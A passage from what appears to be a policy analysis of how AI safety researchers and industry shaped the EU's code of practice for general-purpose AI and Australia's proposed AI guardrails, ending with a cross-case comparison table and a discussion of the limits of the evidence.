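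Companies pushed hard against the drafts. In February 2025 Meta's head of global affairs said the company would not sign the text as it stood, and in April the US government's mission in Brussels wrote to the Commission to object. Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, which most other participants did not. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that industry significantly shaped the code and that companies kept considerable discretion over how to comply. It cites Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati, who argued shortly before publication that American firms were weakening the text.

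Some of the changes between drafts support them. The November draft included large-scale discrimination among the main risks that developers had to assess, but by March the drafters had moved it to an optional list. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control stayed on the compulsory list throughout. Civil rights campaigners therefore lost more than safety researchers did. This may reflect who was drafting, but it may equally reflect what companies would accept, since several large developers were already testing for weapons and cyberattacks under their own safety frameworks.

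The Act itself is the best rival explanation for the code's main duties. It already required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, and one of its introductory paragraphs mentions weapons, cyberattacks and problems of human control. So any competent drafters would have covered these subjects. The experts' influence would be in setting the details, such as how much outside testing to ask for, and in keeping them through three rounds of lobbying.

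Eight days after the code came out, Meta refused to sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed all of it, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The underlying duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act's timetable let the Commission enforce them with fines from August 2026. The code therefore has some legal weight, which neither NTIA's report nor the California report had, but its drafters had to produce a text that large developers would agree to sign.

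### Australia's mandatory guardrails

Australia's consultation on responsible AI ran from June to August 2023. That July, a royal commission published its report on Robodebt, a government scheme that had unlawfully used an algorithm to claim money back from people on welfare. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have encouraged people to respond to the consultation. It may also have made ministers more willing to consider binding rules, whatever the 510 submissions contained.

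In its interim response in January 2024, the government matched public concerns with planned actions and answered points from individual submissions, including those from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual. The main concrete step in the response was the temporary expert group.

In September 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory guardrails and opened a four-week consultation on them. Developers and users of AI in high-risk settings would have had to test systems before release, monitor them afterwards and ensure that people could intervene. Husic proposed the same duties for the most capable general-purpose models, arguing that nobody could foresee all their uses. Safety researchers had made this argument for years, but the guardrails also resembled the EU's rules for high-risk systems, so officials could have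 written something similar without the expert group.

Business groups warned that a new law would duplicate existing ones and discourage investment. Husic lost his post after the May 2025 election. That August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked existing laws for gaps. In December 2025 the government published a National AI Plan that dropped the proposal for separate mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws, with a new AI Safety Institute to test models and advise regulators.

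The new institute was some consolation for safety researchers, though Australia had already joined other governments in supporting a network of such institutes in 2024. A change of minister and a stronger concern with productivity explain the main proposal's failure much better than any published finding that the guardrails were technically unsound. The expert group's term had ended in the month Husic published his proposal. If its members had still been meeting, they could have answered technical objections, but they would have had little to offer a minister whose main worry was economic growth.

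### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who wrote the main text | Did researchers and industry agree? | Did the government change course? | Best rival explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US open weights | Officials | Mostly | No | Officials already favoured openness |
| California, 2025 | Experts wrote the report, legislators the law | On disclosure, much less on audits | Yes, from a veto to a disclosure law | Newsom wanted a law that industry could accept |
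| California, 2026 | Experts advised on the recommendations | In part | Yes, towards audits and shutdown powers, though not yet in law | Cyberattacks by AI agents and public alarm |
| EU code | Independent experts | On some risks, not on the level of detail | It kept the code but softened parts of it | The AI Act already required the main duties |
| Australian guardrails | Officials, with expert advice | No | Yes, away from binding rules | A new minister and economic priorities |

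Researchers had an advantage when they wrote the text. The experts in California and the EU could include a recommendation without persuading an official, and they decided which comments to act on. But legislators left outside testing out of SB 53 even though experts had recommended it, and the EU drafters needed companies to sign the text. NTIA's officials adopted the researchers' central idea even though the researchers didn't write the text there.

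Agreement with industry seems to have mattered more. Marginal risk and published safety frameworks both suited large companies reasonably well, and they entered official policy within about two years. Compulsory audits did not, and Newsom supported them only after AI agents had attacked real targets. The EU is a partial exception, since its code kept some outside testing despite strong opposition. Companies there were arguing about the details of a law that already bound them, so defeating the code would not have removed their duties.

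However, when researchers and companies want the same thing, an outsider can hardly tell which of them persuaded the government. The influence of research is therefore hardest to demonstrate in the cases where it seems to have succeeded. In Australia, research may have had some influence even though researchers lost. Without experts involved, the government might have dropped the guardrails sooner or never proposed them.

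These four cases can't show how often research changes policy, because they all attracted attention for the visible part researchers played in them. If research changed only one AI policy in 50, someone looking for good examples could still find four. A study that quietly persuaded a junior official would leave no record.

The cases also can't show which factor caused the outcome. Suppose only three things mattered: whether experts wrote the text, whether industry agreed and whether a crisis had just occurred. These can combine in eight ways, but there are only five episodes, counting California twice. None of them shows what happens when experts write the text, industry is united against it and no law or crisis forces the government to act.

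The cases are also not independent. Bommasani had a role in three of them. Bengio chaired an EU working group and reviewed the California draft. Markus Anderljung, Marietje Schaake's vice-chair in Brussels, also reviewed that draft. When the same proposals appear in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels, it may be because several governments found the research convincing or because they consulted the same few dozen people.
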